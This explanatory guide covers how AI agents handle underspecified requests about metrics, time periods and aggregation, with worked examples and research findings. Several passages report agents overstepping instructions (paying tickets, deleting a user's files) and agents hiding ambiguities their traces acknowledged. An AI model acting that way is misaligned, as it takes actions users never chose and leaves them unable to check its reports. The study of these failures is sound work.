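# Ambiguous and Underspecified Instructions to AI Agents: Finding, Testing and Resolving Gaps in Metric, Time and Aggregation

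## What makes a request underspecified

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running database queries, writing code, editing files or sending messages. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out. Someone who asks "which store did best last quarter?" has not said whether "best" means revenue, profit or growth, whether the quarter follows the calendar or the company's financial year, or whether an online order collected in a store counts towards that store's total.

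Filling in all of those blanks gives a *reading* of the request, which is an interpretation precise enough to act on. A request is *underspecified* if, even with all the available context, it fits two or more readings that lead to different results. The store question has a *metric gap* (it does not specify which quantity to measure), a *temporal gap* (it does not specify which period, calendar, date field or time zone applies) and an *aggregation gap* (it does not specify how to group, count, weight or combine the individual records). An agent has to deal with all three gaps, even if only by guessing.

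An agent that misreads a request may act on it before a person sees the mistake, whereas a chatbot only produces the wrong text for a person to read. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to "handle" a pending request. The agent pays overdue tickets before the user learns that there was a choice, although declining, or just notifying the user, would have fitted the instruction equally well. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, gives a starker example in which the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

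Answering a question about data deletes nothing, but a wrong reading of the question can be invisible in the result. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that build predictive models from a prompt and a set of data files. When such an agent predicts the wrong column, the code still runs and the output still has the right format, so whoever uses it next gets no sign that the agent solved a different problem.

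### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness and from missing information. A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "bat" does (the animal, the club). A word is vague if its meaning has no sharp boundary, as with "bald". Agents meet the same problem with "recent". An order from yesterday is recent and one from 2015 is not, but English doesn't fix the day an order stops being recent. A request can also be worded clearly but leave out a fact the listener needs. If someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto announces a visit to "one of my sisters", the phrase is unambiguous, but the listener doesn't know which city to book a ticket to.

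Ambiguous words, vague words and missing information each need a different repair. When a word is ambiguous, the agent has to choose from a short list of meanings. A vague word requires a cut-off, and where the agent sets it can change the answer. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how budget relates to rating among low-budget horror films. The expected answer, a correlation of −0.1259, depends on treating films under $1,000,000 as low-budget; other thresholds give other correlations. Missing information has to come from outside the sentence, such as from a document, a database or the user.

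Papers on agents often call all of these "ambiguity", so a benchmark with that word in its name may contain few words that are ambiguous in the linguist's sense. In the store question, "best" clearly enough means "ranks highest", but the question doesn't specify the scale for the ranking.

Whether a request is underspecified depends on both its words and its context. She and colleagues describe ambiguity as a property of the language and underspecification as something that arises between a query and its context, so the same query can be underspecified in one setting and fully specified in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which leaves open whether the meat should arrive cooked. It should if the customer ordered at a restaurant, but not if they ordered at a butcher's. An agent's context includes the conversation so far, today's date,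 the tables it can query and any documentation it can open. "Last quarter" is fully specified if the agent can read a company reporting guide that defines the quarters, and underspecified if it has no such guide. A tester therefore can't tell from the sentence alone whether a request is underspecified.

### What users expect the agent to supply

People leave things out for good reason. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) describes conversation as a joint effort governed by a cooperative principle, under which speakers should contribute what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Under the principle's more specific maxims of quantity, they should be as informative as that purpose requires, and no more so. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Grice had doubts about the "no more so" half, and allowed that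 saying too much might merely waste time. Another maxim is "Avoid ambiguity", so Grice's account does not excuse every loose request.

In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) apply this account to questions about tables of data. In their view, users omit what they expect a competent partner to fill in. They call this filling-in *grounding*, which means tying each part of a question to a concrete operation or a concrete selection of data. Their example is "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?"

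Part of the grounding is *user-provided*, such as the name of the city. A phrase like "past 20 years" would also count, since anyone who knows the current year can work out the dates. *Conventional grounding* covers whatever a near-universal convention or common sense settles. "Highest mountain" means the highest in the world, and likewise "Copenhagen" means the Danish capital, not the village in New York State. *Selective grounding* is the choice the user leaves to the system among a few well-defined, reasonable options. The average could be a mean or a median, summer could run from June to August or from solstice to equinox, and the figure could cover last summer or the last thirty summers.

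Gomm and colleagues call a query *cooperative* if the user's words plus reasonable inference lead to at least one valid reading. A cooperative query is also *unambiguous* if it needs no selective grounding, which was true of only a small share of the queries in the 15 datasets they examined. Without a city, the query "What is the average temperature?" gives the system no sound basis for choosing a place, because no convention supplies one and there is no short list of sensible candidates. Gomm and colleagues call such a query uncooperative and its ambiguity irresolvable. Whether a query is cooperative depends on the context, since a thermostat app could answer the same question.

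The account is weaker on users who do not know what they have left out. Gomm and colleagues describe selective grounding as a deliberate choice to give the system discretion. Yet they also cite the information scientist Nicholas Belkin, who held that people cannot specify exactly what they need, because the need arises from gaps in their knowledge. A user who does not know that summer has two definitions has not delegated the choice between them, but the agent receives the same words as it would from a user who has.

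### Ambiguity as a defect

Gomm and colleagues argue against what they call the prevailing response to ambiguity, which treats it as a technical deficiency. In this view, the query has a single intended reading, and the system's job is to detect the ambiguity, classify it and recover that reading.

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view. Its leading example is the question "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" For 2023, Meta's filing supports $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for Family of Apps, one of its two reporting segments. *FinInteract* treats the company-wide figure as the intended answer and the segment figure as the default a non-expert would assume, and argues that a capable agent should notice the ambiguity and ask. An accountant might well object that "operating income" conventionally refers to the whole company, that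 nobody who wanted one segment would phrase the question that way, and that asking would only annoy the user. The wording alone can't settle whether the agent should ask, because that depends on how strong the convention is and who is asking.

Each view requires different things of an agent. If ambiguity is a defect, the agent must detect it reliably and stop when it finds any. She et al. apply a strict version of this approach. They built a guardrail, a program that intercepts each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the context would equally support a different one. If ambiguity is part of cooperation, the agent needs to know the conventions of the field, choose sensibly where the user left room, disclose its choices so that the user can object, and consult the user when no reading has enough support.

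In practice an agent can satisfy both, because She and colleagues apply their check only to actions that change something, such as emails, file edits and payments, and not to lookups. Published guidance from AI developers leans toward the cooperative approach. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while one who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes agents that fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

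### The possible responses

An agent that faces an underspecified request has five options. The replies below, with invented stores, show each one applied to the store question.

| Response | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | "Should I rank the stores by revenue or by profit?" |
| State an assumption and proceed | "Leeds, taking 'best' as highest revenue and the quarter as July to September." |
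| Give several answers | "Leeds by revenue, York by profit." |
| Decline | "I can't rank the stores without a definition of 'best'." |
| Assume silently | "Leeds." |

A clarifying question is one whose answer would rule out some readings of the request, so "Would you like a chart?" does not count. An agent can also give several answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a practical method for this, in which the model rewrites the question as up to five self-contained interpretations, which should lead to meaningfully different answers, and answers each one.

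An assumption is silent if the agent doesn't disclose it, even if the model noticed the ambiguity. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long answer, sorts responses by whether the agent asks for clarification, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no recognition of the problem. The label "no recognition" describes only the response the user gets, and the agent may still have noticed the problem while working. Stoisser and colleagues found that agents almost never flagged an ambiguity in their final answers, even where their working traces acknowledged it.

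Tests also classify agents' responses differently. *AgentHabit* (2026) separates agents that ask and wait from agents that ask while delivering a result, and adds a category for agents that drop the affected part of the task without explanation. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a clarifying question, or an answer that covers several interpretations, as a proper abstention, so a model can get a high abstention score without refusing anything.

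Under OpenAI's guidance, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), a model should usually attempt an answer and tell the user what further information would help. The exceptions are requests whose meaning is completely unclear, tasks too difficult to complete reasonably with the information available, and cases where a wrong assumption would be too harmful, such as making a financial transaction or sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. The guidance also discourages trivial questions because they waste the user's time.

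### The simple rule for testing

Testing requires a more precise definition, which Stoisser and colleagues provide. The agent observes a prompt and a package of data, together written *o*, and *C(o)* is the set of readings that *o* admits. A well-calibrated agent asks if and only if |*C(o)*| > 1, meaning that more than one reading fits the context. Otherwise, it commits to the single remaining reading. This rule gives every test case a right answer. It penalises both *under-asking*, which is failing to ask when the agent needed an answer, and *over-asking*, which is asking when the request was already clear.

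It is hard to decide which requests to count as underspecified because, strictly speaking, nearly every request has more than one reading. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The user has not said what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. A description that settled everything would be almost as detailed as the image's pixels, so good requests leave inessential details unstated.

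Testers therefore count a request as underspecified only if its plausible readings lead to different actions. Stoisser and colleagues keep a test case only if at least two readings remain reasonable after a look at the data and the choice between them changes what a competent solver would do. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, treats a request as unresolved only if two plausible readings still require different choices on the site. If one item satisfies every plausible reading, the agent doesn't need to ask.

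A choice that changes the outcome may still not call for a question, because the user may not care. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a good test in its instructions to the agent: would a real user be satisfied with any valid option, or do they probably have a specific intent that they failed to communicate? Someone who wants "a table for two somewhere nice on Friday" may be happy with any of a dozen restaurants, but an agent following the simple rule would count a dozen readings and have to ask.

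Counting readings also ignores how likely each one is and how much choosing the wrong one would matter. Wang and colleagues score the ambiguity of a question as log₂ *k*, where *k* is the number of plausible readings. The Meta question has three (the whole company and its two segments), which gives 1.58 bits. The score would be the same if one reading were ten times as likely as the others, or if the three figures differed by only a few dollars. Pranav M R and colleagues instead value a clarifying question by how much its answer would improve the expected outcome. If the breakfast picture is for a furniture catalogue, it is probably worth asking about the table but not the food.

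The rule also doesn't allow for the cases in the middle of the table above. An agent that reports both of Meta's figures, clearly labelled, gives most users what they need in one line, yet it loses marks under the rule for not asking. This does little harm in the tests that Stoisser and colleagues ran, where an agent has to submit one set of predictions, but it matters for ordinary questions. They acknowledge other limits too. The intended reading in their tests is a scoring convention carried over from the original task, and they don't claim it is the only correct one. The program that answers the agent's question is also always available, always truthful, and holds exactly the missing fact. A manager who asks which store did best, however, may be in a meeting when the agent's question arrives, or may never have thought about which kind of profit they meant.

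## How vague metrics, periods and aggregations change an answer

A manager asks an agent "Which store did best last quarter?" on 10 May 2026. The firm has two stores, North and South, and its fiscal year (the twelve months it uses for its accounts) starts on 1 February. The agent can see these invented figures, with sales and refunds in thousands of dollars:

| 2026 | North gross sales | North refunds | North orders | South gross sales | South refunds | South orders |
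|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 10 | 600 | 30 | 1 | 500 |
| February | 30 | 5 | 300 | 35 | 1 | 500 |
| March | 30 | 5 | 300 | 40 | 1 | 500 |
| April | 30 | 5 | 300 | 40 | 1 | 500 |

"Best" could mean highest gross sales or highest net sales (gross sales minus refunds). "Last quarter" could mean January to March, the latest complete calendar quarter, or February to April, the firm's latest complete fiscal quarter. The agent could also compare the stores by their totals or by their average per order. With two options for each of these three choices, the instruction has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible readings.

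Take North from January to March. Its gross sales are 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 and its refunds are 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, so its net sales are 100, or $100,000. It filled 600 + 300 + 300 = 1,200 orders, which makes $83.33 of net sales per order. The same arithmetic gives all eight comparisons:

| Period | Sales | Compared by | North | South | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Gross | Total | $120,000 | $105,000 | North |
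| January–March | Net | Total | $100,000 | $102,000 | South |
| February–April | Gross | Total | $90,000 | $115,000 | South |
| February–April | Net | Total | $75,000 | $112,000 | South |
| January–March | Gross | Per order | $100.00 | $70.00 | North |
| January–March | Net | Per order | $83.33 | $68.00 | North |
| February–April | Gross | Per order | $100.00 | $76.67 | North |
| February–April | Net | Per order | $83.33 | $74.67 | North |

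North wins five readings and South wins three, but North isn't necessarily the safer answer, because the readings aren't equally likely. A manager who asks which store did best probably means totals, and South wins three of the four readings that use totals.

Changing a single choice can change the winner:

- On total sales for January to March, North leads by $15,000 gross, but South leads by $2,000 net.
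- On total gross sales, North leads by $15,000 for January to March, but South leads by $25,000 for February to April.
- On net sales for February to April, South leads by $37,000 in total, but North leads by nearly $9 per order.

The answer changes because North had a very good January, which the fiscal quarter leaves out, and because it refunds a sixth of its sales and takes fewer but larger orders than South.

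The effect of each choice also depends on the others. Choosing gross or net changes the winner only if the agent compares totals for January to March. If the manager wants the average per order, North wins regardless of the other two choices. Twelve pairs of readings differ in exactly one choice, and the winner changes in five of them. In three of those five, the difference is whether the agent compares totals or averages.

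In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), many AI agents tested the same hypotheses on the same data. A single choice of method could account for nearly all the variation between their estimates, and agents that made the same choice carried it out in similar ways. A reviewer therefore gains more from finding the choice that changes the answer most than from listing every gap in the request.

### Which quantity to measure

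OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue differently. According to Semafor, when a customer buys $1 worth of tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) through a cloud partner such as Amazon, OpenAI counts only its 20-cent cut as revenue, whereas Anthropic counts the whole dollar. Counting the gross amount would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's annualised revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that neither approach is necessarily wrong. Anthropic sees itself as the principal in each sale, roughly the party responsible for delivering the product, and a principal may report gross revenue. An agent that looked up both companies' revenue and compared the figures would be comparing different quantities.

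Companies also choose how to calculate "annualised" revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* explains that both companies multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. If a company is growing fast, the result is much higher than what it earned over the year. Dong (2026), in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 at about $4.6 billion, when its published annualised figure was above $9 billion. Investors tried to put the two companies' figures on a common basis but concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately. So if an agent passes on one of these numbers without its definition, the user may be unable to convert it later.

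A figure can also be correct but rest on an implausible reading of the question. Wang and colleagues ask "What were General Electric's revenues?" and accept two figures from the company's filing. One, $67.95 billion, is the total. The other, $26.79 billion, counts only revenue recognised at a single moment, such as when the company delivers a product, and excludes revenue from services recognised over time. Hardly anyone who asks for a company's revenues wants only that part. Wang and colleagues concede that in most of their nine cases of this kind, neither figure is the total a non-expert would expect.

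Some requests, like the one about the stores, name no quantity. Stancil, in *Building a better data agent benchmark*, calls the question "Which marketing campaign performed the best?" common, important and very vague. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) gives the example of "top performers", which could refer to sales volume, performance ratings or customer satisfaction scores. Ordinary nouns can also be ambiguous. Stancil notes that a company's marketing, sales and engineering teams may each define "account" differently. "Active customers" might be everyone with a paid plan, everyone who bought something in the past 90 days, or everyone who logged in this month.

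The choice of metric can reverse a finding. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports 4,392 analyses of one immigration dataset, all produced by AI agents and all of which passed a review of their methods. Some measured the stock of immigrants (how many live in a country), and others measured the flow (how many arrive over a period). After adjustment for the other choices, using stocks was associated with about a ninth of the odds of a positive conclusion, and using flows with about five times the odds. The agents played analysts with different beliefs and tended to make choices that suited those beliefs. A user who saw only one of the analyses would have had no reason to suspect this.

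### Queries that run but calculate the wrong concept

An agent can also pick a quantity that doesn't match the request, and the query will still run. Mahmud and Kandogan (2026), in *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, gave 236 requests about finance, human resources and public safety to an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All 236 queries ran, but after reading them, the researchers judged that 153 (65%) calculated something other than what the request meant. They found a similar share, 88 of 130 (68%), among harder questions from BIRD, a benchmark for database queries.

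Some of these queries used a count in place of a rate. Asked for the intersections with the highest fatality rate, the agent ranked them by total deaths, which favours busy intersections. Suppose one intersection had 4 deaths in 400 collisions and another had 2 deaths in 20. The agent would rank the first higher, even though a collision at the second is ten times as likely to be fatal. In another case, the agent looked for the "most demanding job titles" by counting job postings, which found the most advertised jobs.

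Other queries contained thresholds that nobody had supplied. The agent counted collisions as "severe" if at least 10 people were injured, and withdrawals as "unusually large" if they were above 10,000. For "reportable transactions", it chose a cut-off of 50,000, although a regulation or company policy defines what is reportable. A newer model might well avoid the mistake about rates, but it still couldn't work out a bank's reporting threshold from the bank's transactions.

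Mahmud and Kandogan count all of these as failures, but some are plain mistakes and others result from gaps in the request. The query that used total deaths as a rate is wrong on any reading. "Unusually large", however, has no single correct cut-off. The researchers suggest the average plus two standard deviations, but the largest 1% of withdrawals would be just as defensible. Their corrected fatality rate, deaths per recorded collision, is also one of several options, since a traffic engineer might want deaths per vehicle passing through. The figure of 153 therefore depends on how the researchers interpreted each request. A tester should record queries that no reading supports separately from those that follow one reading without disclosing it.

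### Which period the request covers

Fiscal calendars cause many errors even when the user names the period. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) gave agents 500 questions about company figures and tools to query the database of Daloopa, the financial data company where both work. The best agent answered 90.8% correctly, and 29 of its 46 errors came from confusing periods. Accuracy was about 96% for companies whose fiscal year ends in December and 65% for those whose year ends in March, although the March group had only 17 questions.

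One question concerned Smith & Wesson's fourth quarter of fiscal 2015. The company's fiscal year ends in April, so the quarter ran from February to April 2015, but agents looked up October to December. Kim and Huang give the quarter as January to March, which is a month early. Labels for whole years also differ. Daloopa files the year from April 2022 to March 2023 under 2022, the year it began, but the agent looked under 2023. The tools' documentation didn't explain this convention, so reading the question more carefully would not have helped.

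Some designers define time periods in advance. The instructions to the data agent in *ProSPy* (2026) define a quarter as a calendar quarter and tell the agent to convert phrases like "last month" into fixed dates before it queries anything. This makes the agent predictable, and anyone who opens the query can see the dates. But at the firm with two stores, such an agent would always use January to March. A manager who thinks in fiscal quarters would get the wrong quarter each time, and would find out only if the answer included the dates.

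"Last" can also mean a completed period or a rolling one. On 10 May, "last month" is either April or the period from 10 April to 9 May. "Last quarter" could loosely mean the three months up to yesterday, but the agent can't calculate that total from the monthly table. Unfinished periods cause a different problem. If the manager asks on 10 May how this calendar quarter compares with the previous one, an agent that adds up whatever is in the table compares 40 days with 90, and may report a collapse in sales.

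An agent also needs a date to count back from. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* notes that "last year" could depend on today's date, the fiscal year or the dates in the data. If a table stops in December 2024 and somebody asks about "last year" in May 2026, a query for 2025 returns nothing. The agent may use 2024 instead, which is reasonable if it mentions the change in its answer.

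Many expressions of time have no exact boundary. *AmbiSQL* (2025) gives the example of "after the 2018 World Cup", which could mean after the final match or after the year of the tournament. The final was on 15 July, so the two readings differ by five and a half months of data. "Recent" needs only a cut-off, but words like "sustained" and "recurring" need both a duration and a pattern. Mahmud and Kandogan's agent supplied neither when it translated "sustained negative balance" into a balance below zero, a condition that an account meets after a single day in the negative.

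Even when the start and end of a period are settled, a record may have several dates that could place it inside or outside that period. An order, for example, has dates for when the customer placed it, when it shipped and when the payment cleared. In the two-store example, suppose that $3,000 of the refunds North paid in January were for purchases made in December. Dating refunds by payment gives North the $100,000 of net sales shown above for January to March. If refunds are dated by the original sale instead, and nothing else changes period, North has $103,000, which puts it ahead of South's $102,000.

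Kim and Huang found an example of this in a forecast by Domo, a software company. As of 11 March 2021, Domo expected revenue of at least $56.5 million in the first quarter of its fiscal 2022. Daloopa files a forecast under the period in which the company announced it, so agents that searched under the quarter being forecast found $60 million, a figure from a later announcement.

Time zones matter most for short periods. Many databases store times in UTC, the international reference time. A sale at 11.30 pm on 31 March in New York happens at 3.30 am on 1 April in UTC, so a query that groups sales by UTC date counts it in the next quarter. One late sale hardly affects a quarterly total, but daily totals can change much more. In Los Angeles in summer, everything a shop sells after 5 pm falls on the next day in UTC.

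### When a "wrong" answer is another valid reading

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a sensor worn by people with diabetes that measures their glucose every few minutes. In *If Only My CGM Could Speak*, Cui, Emami and colleagues (2026) built an agent that answers questions about a wearer's own readings. A language model first rewrites the question with exact dates and measures, then chooses functions that run on the user's device, and finally puts the result into words. For each test question, the researchers chose one set of functions and dates and used the output as the reference answer. The agent's number had to come within 1% of it.

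The best models scored 94% on questions generated from templates, which named the measure and the dates. The best score was 88% on questions the researchers derived from interviews with three wearers, and the models' choice of functions also matched the reference less often on these questions.

Cui and colleagues found that some of the errors were valid answers to a different reading of the question. "How was my blood glucose yesterday?" could call for an average, a warning about a sharp drop at 3 pm or a chart of the whole day. The reference answer included only one of these, so an agent that reported the drop lost marks even though the user might well have wanted to know about it. In another case, the reference answer used noon to 5 pm for "this afternoon" and the agent used 1 pm to 6 pm, so their numbers differed although both periods were reasonable.

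The researchers attribute "a meaningful portion" of the errors to ambiguity but don't give a count. A smaller experiment, which gives a rough idea, let the agent ask for clarification once on each of 63 ambiguous questions for each of four wearers. A simulated user (a program that knows the missing details) answered. Average accuracy rose from 85% to 89%.

One of these questions asked how much glucose varied "around dawn". Without asking for clarification, the agent used 4 am to 7 am over two months, but the simulated user wanted 4 am to 6 am on a single day. The wording gave no indication of which day. Ambiguity does not explain every error, though. About a tenth of the answers were still wrong after clarification, and the agent's choice of functions got worse for one wearer.

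Cui and colleagues responded by having the agent state the period in its answer, with a phrase such as "Based on your data from 12 PM to 5 PM". The user can then check whether the agent's definition of "afternoon" matches their own.

### How to combine the records

The glucose agent also has to calculate averages. A common measure is time in range, the share of readings between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Suppose a wearer's sensor records 280 readings on Monday, with 210 (75%) in range. On Tuesday the sensor is off for most of the day and records only 70, with 14 (20%) in range. The wearer asks for their average time in range over the two days.

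- Averaging the two daily figures gives (75 + 20) ÷ 2 = 47.5%.
- Pooling all the readings gives (210 + 14) ÷ (280 + 70) = 64%.
- Leaving out days when the sensor recorded less than 70% of the time gives 75%, because only Monday remains.

All of these are arithmetically correct. Averaging the daily figures gives each day equal weight, so Tuesday's few readings count as much as Monday's many. Pooling instead gives each reading equal weight. Cui and colleagues' functions average the daily figures and report the result both for all days and for well-recorded days only. In their worked example, a wearer's time in range fell 6 points on well-recorded days, from 78% last week to 72% this week, but 10 points on all days, from 86% to 76%.

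This problem happens not to affect the two-store figures. North's average order is the same every month and South fills the same number of orders every month, so averaging the monthly averages gives the same result as pooling the orders. An agent that always averages the monthly averages would pass that test but fail on other data.

The agent also has to choose the unit for an average, such as orders or customers, and that choice can change which store ranks higher. Suppose North's 1,200 orders from January to March came from 1,200 different people, while South's 1,500 came from 750 repeat customers. North has higher gross sales per order ($100 against $70), but South has higher gross sales per customer ($140 against $100).

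Duplicate records may expose a gap in the request or lead to a plain error. If one person has two accounts with the same email address, the user has to say whether that makes one customer or two. But if the agent matches a $100 order to two partial refunds, the order may appear in two rows and add $200 to sales, which is wrong however the request is read. Mahmud and Kandogan's agent made a similar mistake when it calculated the total repaid on a loan by adding the amount borrowed to all the monthly payments, which counted the borrowed sum twice. To test for this kind of error, Stancil's benchmark has the agent judge whether an analysis of racing drivers' lap times counted laps with several pit stops more than once.

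The answer also depends on how the agent treats missing values. If three branches report 10, 20 and nothing, the average is 15 if the agent skips the third branch and 10 if it treats the blank as zero. For medical events, Cui and colleagues' grading instructions distinguish missing data from zero events, because low glucose may have occurred on a day without data. One wearer in their data had 86% of readings missing.

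Small words can also determine the form of the result. *AmbiSQL* includes the request "Show me users by registration date", where "by" could mean sorting users by date, grouping them by date, or showing only those who registered on certain dates.

Words such as "each", "every" and "all" can also make a question ambiguous, because it may be unclear how they apply to the rest of the sentence. Linguists call this scope ambiguity, and *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) includes 501 examples of it among its 1,277 ambiguous database questions. One is "What activities does each gym offer?" Suppose FitLife offers yoga and Zumba, and Flow offers only yoga. If the question is about each gym separately, the answer has three rows: FitLife with yoga, FitLife with Zumba, and Flow with yoga. If it is about what all the gyms have in common, the answer is just yoga. The query for the first reading lists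 each gym with each activity it offers. The query for the second counts how many gyms offer each activity and keeps only those offered by every gym.

Saparina and Lapata asked several models to write a query for every reading. Llama3-70B covered the readings best, but it found both for only 2.9% of the scope questions. When it got at least one right, it chose the separate-gyms reading more than 80% of the time. The models date from 2024, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

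The preference is understandable, since most people who ask what "each gym" offers probably want a list for each gym. The model failed because its instructions asked for every reading and it usually gave only one. *AMBROSIA* deliberately leaves out missing values and output format, so a good score on it doesn't measure how an agent handles those.

### Checking a request and its answer

Reviewers can't rely on noticing a second reading unprompted. Wang and colleagues showed five annotators questions from *FinInteract* with the matching passages from company filings, and asked for the correct answers. The filings supported two answers to every question, but fewer than 8% of the annotators' reports mentioned a second one. The annotators were unanimous on 93% of the questions. Some of that agreement may reflect a convention about what the words mean, but it could equally mean that everyone overlooked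 the same reading.

Working through a fixed set of questions is more reliable. The right-hand column below lists signs that the agent made a choice without reporting it. Some appear in the answer, others only in the query.

| Gap | Question to put to the request | Sign of an unannounced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Which definition of this term applies here? | The answer gives "revenue" or "active users" without a definition |
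| Metric | Is this a count or a rate, and a rate per what? | The largest or busiest items top a ranking of risk or quality |
| Metric | Where does "large", "severe" or "low" begin? | The query contains a round number that no user or document supplied |
| Period | Which calendar applies, and what date does "last" count back from? | The answer repeats "last quarter" without start and end dates |
| Period | Should the period be complete? | The latest period shows a sudden drop |
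| Period | Which date field and time zone apply? | The query uses one of several date columns, and the answer doesn't name it |
| Aggregation | Does each record have equal weight, or each group? | The query takes an average of averages |
| Aggregation | What counts as one, and could records repeat? | The total exceeds a known figure, such as the number of customers |
| Aggregation | What happens to missing values? | The answer reports zero for a day or store with no data |
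| Aggregation | Does "each" ask for separate results or shared ones? | The answer is a single list, although the question named several groups |

Running the same request several times can reveal choices that are not visible in a single answer. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an analytics agent at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, 50 business questions three times each. The more capable of the two versions they tested changed which tables it used or how it interpreted the question on 41 of the 50. A user could get a coherent answer each time with no sign that the source had changed.

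A plausible number is also weak evidence that the agent used the right source. On one revenue question, the agent's headline figures came within about 0.3% of the reference even though it had used the wrong table. The two sources happened to agree closely that time, but they may not in another quarter.

An agent may give stable answers to an unclear request because it makes the same unstated choice every time. A reviewer can check for ambiguity more directly by changing one choice in the query, running it again and seeing whether the conclusion changes, as it did with the two stores. The reviewer can ask a model to suggest alternatives, but should run those too. In *Ambiguity Resolution in Text-to-Structured Data Mapping*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B for two interpretations of a sentence about Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots. The model gave the same interpretation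 twice in different words and missed the one in which only the gate agents had to speak Spanish.

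## Choosing a classification of gaps

Gaps in a request can be classified as metric, temporal or aggregation gaps, and researchers have published several other classifications. Testers need a classification to check that their test cases cover more than one kind of gap, and to see which kinds an agent handles badly. The choice matters because the same gap can fall under different headings in different classifications, and some have no heading for it.

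### Schemes for questions about data

The scheme closest to the three gaps comes from Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DV-World*, a test of agents that make charts. In 50 of its tasks the request is vague and the agent can ask a simulated user about it. The scheme has 15 types of gap in three groups:

- *Semantic boundary* covers missing limits, such as "top" without a number, "high" without a threshold or "recent" without a start date.
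- *Computation logic* covers how to calculate the figure, such as a sum or a count, a total or an average, by city or by state.
- *Visual encoding* covers the chart itself, such as whether the bars show raw counts or percentages.

Narrow types help developers repair the agent. "It reports totals when the user wanted averages" is easier to act on than "it fails on aggregation". The drawback is that each type has less data. The 50 tasks contain about 160 gaps in total, so a type that makes up 3% of them has only about five cases.

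*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that require an agent to find everything in a document collection that meets some condition. It uses *boundary vagueness* for phrases without a cut-off, such as "high-impact authors" or "opened recently". *Structural ambiguity* covers sentences that can be parsed in two ways. For example, "Conference papers on climate change in Europe" could mean papers by authors in Europe or papers about Europe's climate. *Granularity* concerns what counts as one item. In the paper's example, the answer to "How many experiments mention dataset X?" is 52 if each paper counts once and 136 if each section does.

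This scheme suits counting tasks, where units and duplicates can change the total more than anything else. However, its subtype for names the model has never come across doesn't belong. The example is a question about the official songs of Ave Mujica, which may be clear to the person asking it but which the agent lacks the knowledge to understand.

For *FinInteract*, Wang and colleagues use five categories of gap in questions about company filings:

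- *Temporal scope*: the period, such as a fiscal or a calendar year.
- *Metric definition*: the accounting basis, such as net income under standard rules or the company's own adjusted figure.
- *Entity scope*: how much of the company the figure covers, as in the question about Meta's operating income.
- *Filing vintage*: the original filing or a later, corrected one.
- *Recognition policy*: the rule for when and how an amount counts, as in the question about General Electric's revenues.

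The categories work well for an agent that reads filings, because each matches a check an accountant would make. Filing vintage is also worth using as a category for any data that somebody may later revise.

Gomm and colleagues designed their scheme to audit existing sets of questions. It separates the procedure (what to calculate, and how) from the data (which entities, period and domain), and words that select data from words that organise the analysis. For example, "California hospitals in 2024" selects a state and a year, while "compare hospitals by state over years" uses states and years to arrange the results. A temporal gap can occur in either role, since a user may not say which months to include or whether to show results by month.

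### Schemes for longer tasks

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers office work, coding and tool use that may take an agent dozens of steps. It classifies missing information as *goal* (what to produce, and what counts as finished), *constraint* (thresholds, rules and methods), *input* (which file, system or version to use) or *context* (jargon, conventions and house rules). "Write the summary" lacks a goal, and "Use the latest dataset" lacks an input. The scheme is useful for agents that work with files, because the schemes for data questions mostly assume that the agent has found the right table.

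Pu and colleagues say they study only missing information, not requests with several valid interpretations. The two are hard to separate, since their own example of a missing constraint, "List top customers", could mean top by revenue or by number of orders.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps goal, context and constraint, and separates *ambiguous* from *missing* information in each, so every task has six underspecified versions. In one task, the original instruction is to give an exact count of the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is to give a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to produce.

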